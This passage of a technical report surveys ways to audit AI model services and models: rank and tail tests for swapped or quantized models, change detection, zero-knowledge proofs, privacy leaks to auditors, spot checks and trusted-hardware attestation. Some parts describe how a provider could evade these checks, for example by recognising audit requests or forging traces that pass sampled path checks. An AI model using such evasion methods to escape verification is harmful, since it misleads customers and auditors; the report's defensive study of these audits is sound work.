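- Model equality testing caught fewer than 20% of quantized copies of smaller models. It did better on larger ones, but when the copy answered only a fifth of the requests, the test flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one.

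### The rank-based uniformity test

Model equality testing usually sends the same prompt many times, which a provider could notice. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one answer per prompt, so its queries can look like normal traffic.

1. The verifier sends 100 ordinary prompts to the service and gets one answer to each.
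2. It runs the declared model itself and generates 100 answers to each prompt.
3. It scores every answer by how far down the declared model's list of likely next tokens its words tend to be.
4. It ranks each of the service's answers among the 100 local ones. An answer that scores above 73 of them gets the rank 0.73.
5. It tests whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the declared model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones. Answers from another model tend to contain words that the declared model finds unlikely, so too many of the ranks are high. With the ranks sorted from lowest to highest as r₁ to rₙ, the test measures unevenness by

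1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over all shares of swapped answers, from 0% to 100%. For 4-bit copies of three models with 3 to 9 billion weights, the average was 39–64%. For 8-bit copies it was 5–13%, compared with 5% for honest services. Hidden instructions that switch off a model's safeguards were much easier to detect, at 86–90%.

Ranks are also less sensitive to harmless differences in format. One real service left out the space at the start of each answer, and model equality testing, which compared the texts character by character, rejected it every time. The rejection rate fell to 21% once the researchers put the space back. The rank test rejected the service 19% of the time without that correction.

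### Honest services that look different

Both tests assume that an honest service runs the model with the same settings as the verifier. But providers choose their own settings, and may add a default instruction to each request, discourage repetition or change the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. A fair test has to accept the model under any of these settings.

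*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated the two earlier tests on 16 to 18 legitimate configurations of each model. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected a service that swapped 10% of its answers.

Their own method uses the fact that a provider's settings affect all answers, whereas dilution affects only some. For every answer, it calculates

z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²),

where sₜ measures how surprising the declared model finds the token at position t, Hₜ is the surprise it would expect there, and σₜ² is the variance. The verifier first finds the temperature at which the z values of all the answers balance out around zero. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. It then counts the answers with z above 3 and rejects the service if there are more than the legitimate configurations would explain. The limit came out at 5 to 8 answers in 200.

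The false rejection rate was at most 6.9% on 26 real services that appeared to be honest. The table shows how often the method detected various substitutes for the open 27-billion-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, using 200 answers of up to 400 tokens.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
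| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row shows that a pass is not proof. Doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't help in that case either. The method also often misses quantized copies. Services that openly used 4-bit weights almost always passed when the answers were short. With longer answers, the method flagged none of the 4-bit copies of the Qwen model and between 2% and 53% of those of Gemma, the other model in the study. In 79% to 99% of audits, it also rejected a service that adds its own instruction to every request, although the provider documents this.

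The rank test and API-TAIL require the declared model's weights, so they work only for open models or for a verifier with white-box access. If the weights are secret, the verifier can compare a reseller with the developer's official service. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, selecting ones that the official model answers consistently and, where useful, that a cheaper model answers differently. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved the provider money, and rejected none of 16 honest services. But 16 is a small sample, and a method that wrongly rejects 17% of honest services would still have a 5% chance of rejecting none of them.

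### Token probabilities and prompts with tied answers

Some services return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with each answer. These numbers carry much more information than the text. Cai and colleagues found that using them was the strongest of the software methods, although the values vary slightly with the hardware and software that run the model.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the model behind a service has changed by repeatedly sending it the letter "x" and requesting one token in return. The method averages the log probability of each token and uses permutation to test whether the averages have changed over time. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Over more than four months, it found 37 suspected changes in 189 model services. No provider confirmed any of them, and two of those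 asked declined to give details. The method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach on a large marketplace return them.

The same group later found a way to do without them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, a model should always pick the more likely word, but when the two are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences decide, so both words appear over repeated queries. Even a small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and then only one word appears.

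One such prompt isn't enough, because if both words are equally likely, three requests to an unchanged model return the same word 25% of the time. With five prompts, the chance of this happening on all of them is 0.1%. Chauvin and colleagues used five prompts with three requests each to monitor 53 services for 23 days, and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public log confirmed that it had switched from a model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

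Both methods detect changes since a starting date. They don't show whether the service ran the declared model on that date, so they are most useful to a verifier that has already checked the model in another way. A provider could also recognise unusual test requests and answer them with the original model. Ordinary prompts make the tests harder to recognise, but Zhu and colleagues haven't tested their method against a provider that knows how it works.

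### Queries compared with proofs of inference

The table compares these tests with Solberg's *Sable*, the proof system for open models. The yearly costs are calculated for hourly checks at the prices of GPT-4.1, a commercial model.

| Method | Answers from the provider | Published cost | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank test | 100, of up to 30 tokens | Not given; the verifier also generates 10,000 answers itself | The service behaved like the declared model during the test |
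| API-TAIL | 200, of up to 400 tokens | Under $0.16 and 2 to 8 minutes on a GPU | The same, for any legitimate settings |
| Tied prompts | 15 per check, of one token | $2.20 a year | The model hasn't changed since the start |
| Log probabilities | 1 an hour, of one token | $0.14 a year | The model hasn't changed since the start |
| *Sable* | Any number | 6.4 cents and 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens | The declared model produced this answer |

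At *Sable*'s rate, proving the 80,000 tokens of a full API-TAIL audit takes about half an hour and costs $1.25. The proofs for that audit now cost only a few times as much as the statistical test, and they would also detect the quantized copies and the previous model version that the test misses. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues called zero-knowledge proofs prohibitively expensive for busy services, but they based that judgment on zkLLM, at whose speed the same audit would take nearly nine hours.

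The difference is much larger for a service that has to prove every answer, since proving takes far longer than running the model. Proofs also require the provider to install the proof system and serve the integer version of the model. A customer can run the statistical tests without asking the provider, so they are the only option when a reseller won't cooperate.

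## What each approach reveals to the verifier

Before agreeing to a check, the lender has to work out what the bank or regulator will learn beyond the agreed result. Besides its weights and training records, the lender may want to protect its architecture and training settings, such as the learning rate, because a competitor could reuse them. A zero-knowledge proof offers the strongest protection, but it hides only what the lender leaves out of the statement being proved.

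### The simulation argument

To show that a proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, cryptographers describe a simulator, a program that doesn't have the secret (here, the model's weights) but produces exchanges that look exactly like real ones. If the verifier could extract a weight from a real exchange, the same method would have to work on a simulated one, which is impossible because the simulator never had the weights.

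Suppose the lender has published the commitment C = w·G + r·H to a weight w, where G and H are public points on an elliptic curve and r is random. It wants to prove that it knows w and r. All numbers in this example are mod 101 to keep them small.

1. The lender picks random numbers a and b and sends T = a·G + b·H.
2. The bank sends a random challenge e.
3. The lender replies with s = a + e·w and t = b + e·r.
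4. The bank checks that s·G + t·H = T + e·C.

With w = 37, a = 50 and e = 2, the lender gets s = 50 + 74 = 124, which is 23 modulo 101. The bank can't work out w from this, because every possible w has an a that gives 23. For example, w = 10 and a = 3 also give 23. The random b hides a in T in the same way.

The simulator first picks e, s and t at random, then computes T = s·G + t·H − e·C. The check in step 4 then succeeds, and the numbers follow the same distribution as in a real exchange. A dishonest lender can't do this, because it has to send T before it knows e.

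The same reasoning applies to a proof about a whole model. Liang and colleagues mask the polynomials in each sumcheck so that the auditor is equally likely to see any polynomial that passes the next check. A simulator can therefore pick one at random.

The simulator in the example chooses e at random, so the argument covers only a bank that does the same. Luck and colleagues assume the same of their auditor, and note that their result extends to dishonest auditors if the underlying proof system is zero-knowledge against them. A lender should ask for this stronger version if the regulator sends its own challenges.

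Some proofs of inference aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg's *Sable* reveals values that depend on the weights, and Allen and colleagues describe faster statistical proofs in which the prover reveals a sample of weights and intermediate results. Zero knowledge covers only the messages the prover sends. In *ZKCache*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) recovered model architectures, though not weights, by running a program on the same processor as the prover.

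### What the statement gives away

The simulator needs the statement, so a proof can't hide anything the statement contains. In zkLLMPoT, the auditor knows the architecture, the measure, the test sequences, the number format and all the lookup tables.

A proof of training usually reveals more, because the trainer has to declare the procedure it followed. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZkAudit, in which the trainer publishes a separate commitment for every training record, so anybody can count the records. The paper suggests hashes as a practical way to make these commitments. With plain hashes, a bank could hash a customer's record and check whether it appears among a lender's commitments.

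The statement also includes the audit result. In the procedures that Luck and colleagues analyse, the auditor learns only whether the model passed, which is at most one bit. An exact score on 1,000 applicants has 1,001 possible values, so it can reveal about 10 bits. Both amounts are tiny compared with the 98,320 bits in a network of 12,290 eight-bit weights.

Repeated audits reveal more, however. If an auditor can repeat a pass-or-fail test on the same 1,000 applicants with thresholds it chooses, it needs only ten tests to find the exact score, because each test can halve the range of possible scores.

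Exact scores on single records can leak far more. Suppose the lender uses logistic regression with 14 inputs. The model then consists of 14 weights and a constant b, and its predicted probability p satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₄x₁₄.

An auditor who knows an applicant's data and true income can compute p from the proved loss, which gives one equation in the model's parameters. Fifteen suitable applicants give enough equations to solve for the whole model, up to rounding errors, even though each of the 15 proofs is zero-knowledge.

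The loss on one record also suggests whether the lender trained on it. Liang and colleagues present this as a feature because an auditor may want to check for particular texts. They also argue that the training data stay hidden because the data enter the proof only through the weights. That is true of the proof messages but not of the loss, since a low loss can be evidence that a record was in the training data. Banaei and colleagues found that the evidence from one record is usually weak.

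A minimum size for test sets doesn't prevent this if the sets may overlap. If the total loss is 40.0 on 100 records and 39.9 on 99 of them, the loss on the remaining record is 0.1.

Audits of the dataset have the same problem. Suppose an auditor using ZkAudit asks how many people in the file have missed a payment, then asks for the same count without 43-year-old dentists in a certain town. If the file contains only one such dentist, the difference between the counts reveals whether that person missed a payment. The lender should agree on the questions and thresholds before the first audit, and keep track of what the answers to all auditors reveal together.

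### Old proofs after a broken assumption

If someone learns to compute discrete logarithms, the commitments in zkLLMPoT will no longer be binding, but they will still hide the weights. According to Liang and colleagues, the openings also hide the weights perfectly, so a verifier that kept old proofs couldn't recover the weights from them even with unlimited computing power.

Most other ways of keeping a secret don't have this advantage. A hash commitment hides the weights only as long as the hash function remains unbroken. If the lender sends its weights to an auditor over an encrypted connection, an eavesdropper can store the traffic and read it once the encryption is broken. This risk is most serious for information that stays sensitive for a long time, such as medical records. A break in 20 years matters less to a company that replaces its model every year.

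### What two servers and the verifier learn

In the two-server protocol of Duddu and colleagues, the training data stay secret only if the operators don't combine their shares, and the lender may never find out if they do. The operators could also combine stored shares years after the run. The lender should require both operators to delete their shares, but it can't check that they did.

The protocol hides the data but not the trained weights, so it is a better fit for a lender that sells its classifier than for one that sells only the classifier's predictions. The lender also shares its training settings so that the servers can reproduce its model.

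### Inferences from the weights

The verifier can also use those weights to learn about the training data. The property inference check carries the same risk because it requires white-box access. A regulator that receives a model to check the share of women in its training data can, with little computation, train another attestation classifier to estimate the share of white people. Suri and Evans found that in some settings the weights reveal as much about the training population as dozens of records drawn from it. Their census models revealed far less, so the lender's exposure may be small.

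Duddu and colleagues argue that a regulator that is curious but follows the protocol "can be trusted not to mount other inference attacks". This is hard to reconcile with their definition, under which such a verifier may misuse any information it has. It can run these attacks on its own computers after the check without breaking the protocol. Duddu and colleagues do acknowledge that a malicious verifier could test for a different property.

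The lender could limit the exposure by committing to each layer separately and opening only the first, since the attestation classifier uses only that layer. The regulator then couldn't run the model, but it could still infer properties of the data from the first layer. Duddu and colleagues didn't test this variant.

White-box access also makes it easier to learn about individuals. In *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026), researchers added test texts to a language model's fine-tuning data, then tried to distinguish them from similar texts they had left out. The most successful method used the model's loss and reached an AUC of 0.62 on one dataset, meaning it ranked a text used in training above an unused one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) warns that such figures can overstate the leak if the two groups of texts differ in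 other ways.

An average also gives little information about the worst cases. According to *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025), language models can reproduce training text word for word, or put a real phone number into a new sentence. The paper proposes a score for each training record that gives an upper bound on how much the finished model can reveal about it. A lender could calculate these scores before handing over a model and decide whether the most exposed records are too sensitive.

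### Training records and checkpoints

Re-running a training record exposes more than any other check. A single checkpoint from late in the run may be almost as useful as the finished model.

How much data the verifier needs depends on how many passes training makes over it. If a model sees each record once, a verifier who re-runs 29 of 1,000 segments needs 2.9% of the records, plus a small sample for memorization tests. The trainer can commit to the rest. But the census classifier trains for 100 passes, so each of 1,000 segments uses a tenth of the records, and 29 random segments together cover about 95% of them.

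Handing over only the checkpoints and withholding the training records could still expose the data. *UniAud* (2025) names gradients, loss values and predictions as sources of leaks about training data. The difference between two consecutive checkpoints comes from the gradients of the records used between them, so it may reveal a good deal about those records if the checkpoints are only a few steps apart.

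### Copying a model through its answers

Black-box queries reveal neither weights nor records directly, but a verifier can train its own model on the answers. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) cites 2016 research that used simple queries to closely reproduce logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks. Later researchers copied models without any real data to use as queries. For language models, Liu and Moitra proved in 2025 that an efficient method can learn any model with a simple structure called low rank. Their theorem doesn't give the number of queries needed to copy a particular commercial model.

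The risk from one audit depends on how much it reveals compared with normal use. A regulator that checks 400 applications gets 400 yes-or-no answers, which is very little if the lender's customers send thousands of applications a day. The audit matters more if the lender has no public service or if the auditor also receives exact probabilities. Answers can also reveal properties of the training data, and Suri and Evans report that simple black-box methods often did surprisingly well at inferring these properties.

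Some fairness audits start by reconstructing the model, which gives the auditor a copy. Ajarra and Basu propose asking only how the model's answers compare across groups. For example, the auditor of a lending model might learn that a man and a woman got the same answer, but not whether the lender accepted or rejected them both. In their experiments, the auditor could estimate fairness accurately while several different models still fitted the answers.

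Choosing a limited set of comparisons that identifies the model has also been proved NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This offers only limited protection, because a particular model, especially a simple one, could still be easy to identify.

Zero-knowledge proofs let the auditor use a large sample without collecting the answers. An accuracy audit with 6,623 applicants gives a black-box auditor 6,623 answers. If the lender instead proves how many answers were correct, the auditor receives at most 13 bits, or one bit if the result is only pass or fail.

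### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects individuals whose records are in the training data, even if the verifier gets the weights. Let A be a training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A small ε means that one record hardly affects which model training produces, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Differential privacy also limits every membership test. If δ is negligible and a test flags 1% of unused records, it can flag at most e^ε × 1% of the records used in training, which is 2.7% for ε = 1 and 20% for ε = 3. For ε = 5 the formula gives 148%, so it sets no limit. A lender that advertises differential privacy should therefore state its ε.

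The guarantee covers anything later computed from the model, so repeated audits of the same model don't weaken it. It doesn't cover repeated audits of the dataset, because those answers come directly from the records, but the lender can add noise to the answers. For a count, noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough, so ε = 0.1 gives an average error of about 10 records. In a file of 48,842 people, that error changes the share of women by only 0.02 percentage points, while the noise hides whether any one person is in the file. The ε values add up, so ten such answers have a total ε of 1. The lender must not choose the noise itself, since it could pick a value that turns a failure into a pass.

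Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about the dataset as a whole. Suri and Evans point out that most such methods aim to keep aggregate statistics accurate, and that removing a sensitive column doesn't help much because other columns are correlated with it. This helps attestation because the verifier can still estimate the share of women in the dataset, though a competitor could estimate such shares too. Duddu and colleagues expect their check to work better on differentially private models if the verifier knows the privacy settings.

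The noise makes the model less accurate and does not stop a verifier from copying the model or using weights it has received.

### Query limits, intermediaries and contracts

Limiting queries makes the model harder to copy, but also makes the audit less precise. Ajarra and Basu describe a fundamental trade-off between confidentiality and reliable auditing. Limits therefore work best with proofs or comparisons that release less information per applicant. A limit also works with private information retrieval, because the lender can count the regulator's encrypted requests without knowing which answers they return.

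The lender could also give everything to an intermediary that reports only the result. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say this is rarely practical. The intermediary needs rare expertise and strong security, which makes audits expensive, and often there is no candidate both sides trust. It also sees all the trade secrets, so the lender has only moved the risk from the bank to another company. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes audits inside trusted execution environments, where the lender has to trust the hardware instead of the auditor's staff and computers.

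Contracts are the cheapest remedy and already common. Allen and colleagues report that organisations pool medical data under data-use agreements, in clouds that comply with US health privacy law, but caution that compliance is not the same as strong security. A contract can forbid a bank from copying the classifier or testing it for customers' records, but the lender would have trouble noticing if the bank did either on its own machines. Contracts work better against a regulated bank with a reputation to lose than against a small company abroad. The lender should also check its agreements with its own data suppliers, because giving a verifier the weights may breach those agreements if the model has memorised the suppliers' records.

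The table compares the approaches without these remedies. "Inferable" means the verifier doesn't receive the item but may be able to estimate part of it.

| Approach | Weights | Training data | Architecture | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of a pass | Hidden | Hidden | Usually revealed | Number format revealed, training settings hidden |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an exact score | Inferable from many scores, especially on single records | Use of single records inferable | Usually revealed | Number format revealed, training settings hidden |
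| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Hidden | Hidden, apart from the audit results and often the number of records | Usually revealed | Usually revealed |
| Proof of inference that opens samples | Partly revealed | Inferable | Revealed | Training settings hidden |
| Retraining by two servers | Revealed | Hidden if the servers don't collude, but inferable from the weights | Revealed | Revealed |
| Property inference from weights | Revealed | Inferable | Revealed | Needed roughly, to train similar shadow models |
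| Re-running a training record | Revealed, with checkpoints | Partly or fully revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Black-box queries | Hidden, but the verifier may be able to copy the model | Inferable | Hidden | Hidden |
| Comparing a service with a trusted copy | Revealed | Inferable | Revealed | Hidden |

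## Lowering the cost with spot checks, sampled proofs and trusted hardware

The procedures that reveal the least to a bank or regulator also take the most computing, largely because they prove every step of a computation. A verifier can reduce the computing by applying them only to some provers, steps or answers. Instead of a proof, it can also rely on a statement about the program, signed by the processor that ran it.

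### Cryptography only on appeal

Duddu and colleagues combine their two ways of attesting training data. The combined method first runs an inference check on the model's weights and falls back on retraining by two servers, which takes 18 to 35 minutes per prover. A zero-knowledge proof of training could replace the retraining.

The scheme has two modes, one of which is for cases where false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. In this mode, the verifier sets the threshold so that 5% of non-compliant provers pass. Provers who pass are finished, and those who fail may request the two-server run. Non-compliant provers have no reason to request it, because the servers would count their records and reject them again. If every compliant prover who fails requests the run, the false rejection rate drops to zero, while the false acceptance rate stays at 5%.

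The inference check takes so little computing that the expected computation per prover is roughly that of a two-server run multiplied by the share of provers who appeal. That share depends heavily on the claim. The table shows the share of honest provers who appeal with the classifier that Duddu and colleagues hardened by training it on altered models.

| Training data | Claim | Honest provers who fail the inference check |
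|---|---|---|
| Census | No women, or only women | 0% |
| Census | About 50% women (40–60%) | 86% |
| Census | 0–20% white people | 94% |
| Hand X-rays | 20–40% female patients | 1% |
| Hand X-rays | 40–60% female patients | 57% |
| Citation graph | 15–17 links per paper | 0% |
| Citation graph | 10–12 links per paper | 80% |

Suppose 100 lenders claim that about half their training records are of women, and 80 of them are right. About 11 of those 80 pass the inference check and 69 appeal. Of the other 20 lenders, one passes and 19 give up. The regulator has to arrange 69 two-server runs, compared with 80 if all the lenders with correct claims went straight to the servers. That saves 3 to 6 hours of server time, and preparing the inference check takes about an hour. For a claim that the data contain no women, the regulator would need hardly any two-server runs.

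An honest prover whose graph has 10 to 12 links per paper would fail four times out of five. It would have no other way to prove its claim, because the two-server protocol can't yet train citation-graph networks.

The scheme does not recheck provers who pass the inference check, so it accepts any non-compliant prover that the check wrongly passes. The 5% false-acceptance rate also applies only to unaltered models. For the claim of about 50% women, the hardened classifier accepted 22% of altered models. At that rate, about four of the 20 non-compliant lenders would pass instead of one.

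### Spot checks on those who passed

In the other mode, the verifier sets the threshold so that only 5% of compliant provers fail. Because so few fail, Duddu and colleagues allow no appeal. For the claim of about 50% women, 82% of non-compliant provers also pass at this threshold, so the verifier checks a random sample of the accepted provers with the two-server run.

Let N be the number of accepted provers, z the number of them who don't have the property, and n the number of spot checks. The chance of finding exactly t of the false ones is

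P(T = t) = C(z, t) · C(N − z, n − t) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 10 of 100 accepted provers are false and the verifier checks 30, the chance of missing all ten is C(90, 30) / C(100, 30), or about 2.3%. The most likely number found is three, which leaves seven false provers with a valid acceptance.

| Spot checks | Chance of finding no false prover | False provers left on average | Server time |
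|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 9 | 3–6 h |
| 30 | 2.3% | 7 | 9–18 h |
| 50 | 0.06% | 5 | 15–29 h |
| 100 | 0% | 0 | 30–59 h |

If ten parties in a group of 100 are cheating, a regulator who checks 30 at random will very likely find at least one. Removing all the cheats requires checking nearly everyone, since even 95 checks have only a 58% chance of finding all ten.

Spot checks can still deter cheating if the penalty is high enough. With 30 checks, a cheating prover has a 30% chance of being caught. If a prover that is caught also loses the benefit of the certificate, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the penalty exceeds about 2.3 times that benefit (0.7 / 0.3).

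The verifier estimates z by running the inference check on its own test models, then uses the estimate to choose n. The estimate will be too low if real lenders cheat more often than the test models suggest, or if they alter their models. The ban on appeals also seems unnecessarily harsh. If 80 honest lenders apply, about four fail by chance, and four more two-server runs would clear them.

### Proofs that follow random paths

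Sampling can also reduce the work for a single answer. Anchuri and colleagues let the verifier inspect a few randomly chosen steps of a forward pass instead of requiring a proof of every step. The proofs are moderately larger, but proving takes milliseconds, compared with the 388 seconds zkLLM takes for one Llama-2-7B inference.

The procedure assumes that someone has published a correct commitment to the weights at the end of training. The commitment is a Merkle tree, so the prover can later open single weights. For each answer, the two sides then do the following:

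1. The prover runs the model and records every neuron's output, or activation. Together these values form the trace. It sends the verifier the answer and a commitment to the trace.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, which determines a path through the network. The path starts at a random output neuron, moves to a random neuron that feeds into it, and continues in this way back to the input.
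3. For each neuron on the path, the prover opens its activation, the activations of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights between them.
4. The verifier checks the openings and recomputes each neuron on the path.

For example, a network might have inputs 1 and 2, two hidden neurons and one output. The first hidden neuron computes 1·1 + 1·2 = 3, the second computes 3·1 − 1·2 = 1, and the output is 2·3 + 1·1 = 7. If the path goes through the first hidden neuron, the verifier checks that 7 = 2·3 + 1·1 and that 3 = 1·1 + 1·2. It doesn't recompute the second hidden neuron's value, and in a large network it would skip nearly all the hidden neurons.

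Checking neurons at random, without following a path, fails in practice, though it would take even less work. Anchuri and colleagues found that when the prover runs a different model, discrepancies appear mostly in the late layers, so a check in an early layer usually passes. A path always includes the late layers and ends at the input, which the verifier knows and the prover can't change.

### What the paths can miss

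The sumcheck proofs of earlier sections catch any wrong result with near certainty. Anchuri and colleagues prove a more limited guarantee, which they call other-model soundness. It covers a prover that honestly runs some other model and commits to that model's real trace. Such a prover passes with probability at most

ε_sep + ε_tst,

where ε_sep is the chance that two models give clearly different answers but similar traces, and ε_tst is the chance that the random path misses the difference between dissimilar traces.

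No theorem guarantees that these two numbers are small. The researchers rely on the observation that networks that behave differently also differ internally, which they tested on two architectures. They trained one copy of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, to distinguish dogs from cats and another to distinguish dogs from squirrels. On 3,522 pictures of dogs, the activations of one copy were clearly inconsistent with the weights of the other. Versions of Llama-2-7B with different fine-tuning also differed on every path tested. The guarantee does not apply to a substitute whose answers are almost the same as the original model's, so it may not cover a lightly quantized copy.

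A prover can also construct a false trace instead of running another model. Anchuri and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, and none passed in millions of sampled paths. But they also explain why checking a single path cannot offer full protection. In the small network above, suppose the trace contains a false value of 3 for the second hidden neuron. The output then appears to be 2·3 + 1·3 = 9, and the check on the output neuron passes. Only a path through the second hidden neuron reveals the error, and the verifier picks that path half the time. In a layer of N neurons, the chance of catching the error can be as low as 1/N.

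The paper argues that the limited guarantee covers every cheating strategy when a model has only two possible answers, as the lender's classifier does, because the prover can only flip the answer. This doesn't seem right, since one false value inside the network may be enough to flip the answer. The 1/N limit would then apply to a yes-or-no classifier as much as to a language model.

Using more paths raises the chance of detection but also reveals more of the model, since the basic version isn't zero-knowledge. If one neuron in a fully connected layer of 4,096 has a false value, the verifier needs about 12,270 paths for a 95% chance of visiting it. By then it has visited about 95% of the layer's neurons and seen the weights leading into each of them. A lender using the basic version therefore can't both give its customers strong protection and keep its model confidential. Anchuri and colleagues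 describe ways to add zero knowledge and expect the result to remain much faster than current proof systems.

The method suits open models and services that answer so many queries that a low chance of detection per query is enough. If each check has a 1% chance of exposing a cheating provider, 300 checks have a 95% chance. The paper also describes a version with two competing servers, which settles disputes much as *Verde* does. It uses repeated halving, which takes about 30 rounds for a billion steps.

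### Auditing a small share of requests

A provider that secretly runs a smaller model saves little money unless it does so often. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) therefore audits only a small random share of a language model's answers. It targets three deviations: a substitute model, weights or arithmetic of lower precision than advertised, and bills for more tokens than the model produced. Overbilling is a particular concern with models that reason before answering, because some providers charge for the reasoning but hide it.

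The provider first publishes a hash of its full-precision model as a reference, then serves customers with the usual 16-bit arithmetic. For each discrete choice the model makes, such as the next token, the provider records the scores behind that choice. It sends the customer a commitment to these scores along with the answer and the token count. The records take about a kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models, and the provider can delete them if nobody asks for an audit within a set time.

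The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals itself only once it has the answer and the commitment. The provider then has to prove how far its recorded scores are from those of the reference model. Simply running the reference model again wouldn't work, because a tiny rounding difference can change one token and thereby all the tokens after it. The proof instead forces the reference model to make the same choices as the original run and compares the scores at each position. One measure of the difference is the total variation distance between the two sets of token probabilities,

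TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

If the service gave three tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the reference model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1. The auditor counts the positions where the distance exceeds one threshold, and flags the answer if their share of all positions exceeds a second threshold. To set the thresholds, the provider runs both the advertised version and the lower-precision version that the auditor wants to rule out on prescribed texts. The auditor then considers the threshold pairs that flag at least 5% of the lower-precision answers, and picks the pair with the fewest false alarms.

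Guo and colleagues tested four open models, using a much smaller model of the same family as the substitute for two of them.

| Model | Positions with distance above 0.1: honest 16-bit | 8-bit | Substitute | 8-bit answers flagged | Substitute's answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% | 5–10% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% | 1–4% | 96–97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested | 2–5% | not tested |
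| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.007% | 1.6% | not tested | 3–10% | not tested |

A single audit will usually miss an 8-bit copy, so the auditor needs many audits to reach a verdict. In the researchers' example, the auditor checks 3,000 answers a day and rejects the provider if it flags more than three. Suppose the provider uses 8-bit arithmetic for a tenth of its answers and the auditor flags 1% of those. The auditor then flags three answers a day on average and rejects the provider on about 35% of days. The chance that the provider avoids rejection for a month is about two in a million.

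A provider that cheats less often is much less likely to be caught. If it uses 8-bit arithmetic for only 1% of answers, the chance of a rejection within a month is below 1%. Using a smaller model for 1% of answers would still be easy to detect, since the auditor flags at least 42% of a substitute's answers and would expect about 13 flags a day.

The verdict also depends on how often the auditor wrongly flags honest answers. Guo and colleagues estimate this rate at below one in 100,000, which would mean the auditor almost never rejects an honest provider on a given day. But they tested only thousands of answers and saw no false alarms, so they extrapolated from the largest distances they observed. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the auditor would reject an honest provider on about 35% of days, as often as the cheating provider in the example. An auditor should measure the rate on far more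 honest answers before imposing penalties.

The researchers didn't test overbilling, but they argue that a provider who adds tokens to the bill is in effect running a different model, one with extra steps that do nothing. The proof also checks that the token count follows from the recorded choices, so it should fail if the provider invents tokens. The proof can't show whether the model's hidden reasoning was longer than the question required.

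These results hold only if the provider cannot recognise the auditor's requests and would cheat only to save or earn money. A provider that wanted to give a few people false answers, whatever the cost, could do so with little risk that those answers would be audited.

### What the audits cost

Recording and committing to the scores reduces the service's throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. The abstract's overhead of "under 1%" refers to this reduction and excludes the audits. Proving one answer takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating it, so 3,000 daily audits take as much machine time as generating 1.2 to 2.7 million answers, although the proofs run on CPUs instead of GPUs. For a service with 300 million requests a day, the audits add 0.4% to 0.9% to the machine time. For a service with a million requests a day, the same 3,000 audits would take more machine time than answering the requests.

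Guo and colleagues say the method needs no trusted hardware, but the proofs in their experiments came from running the reference model inside a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor, not from cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted hardware in principle, but systems such as Solberg's *Sable* cover an integer version of the model, whereas the reference model here uses 32-bit fractions. Until somebody builds a suitable proof system, auditors who use *IMMACULATE* have to trust Intel's hardware.

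### How a processor signs a result

A trusted execution environment shuts out even the operating system and the machine's owner, and it holds a signing key that no software outside it can read. The Laminator system of Duddu and colleagues uses an early form of this technology, Intel's SGX, which protects a single program in an area of memory called an enclave. It attests the share of women in a file as follows:

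1. The lender loads a short Python program, the "measurer", into the enclave. The processor computes a hash that covers the program and the software libraries it uses.
2. The measurer reads the training file and hashes it while reading, so the lender can't swap the file between the hashing and the count.
3. It counts the women and hashes the result.
4. The hardware signs the hash of the program together with the hash of the result, which names the training file by its hash.
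5. The verifier checks the signature with Intel's certificates and looks up the program's hash in a list of approved measurers.

The verifier learns that an approved program produced the result from a file with a particular hash, but doesn't see the file or repeat the count. Any number of banks can check the same signature, and checking takes no longer for a large model than for a small one.

Several signed statements can form a chain if they contain the same hash. The lender's three claims then look like this:

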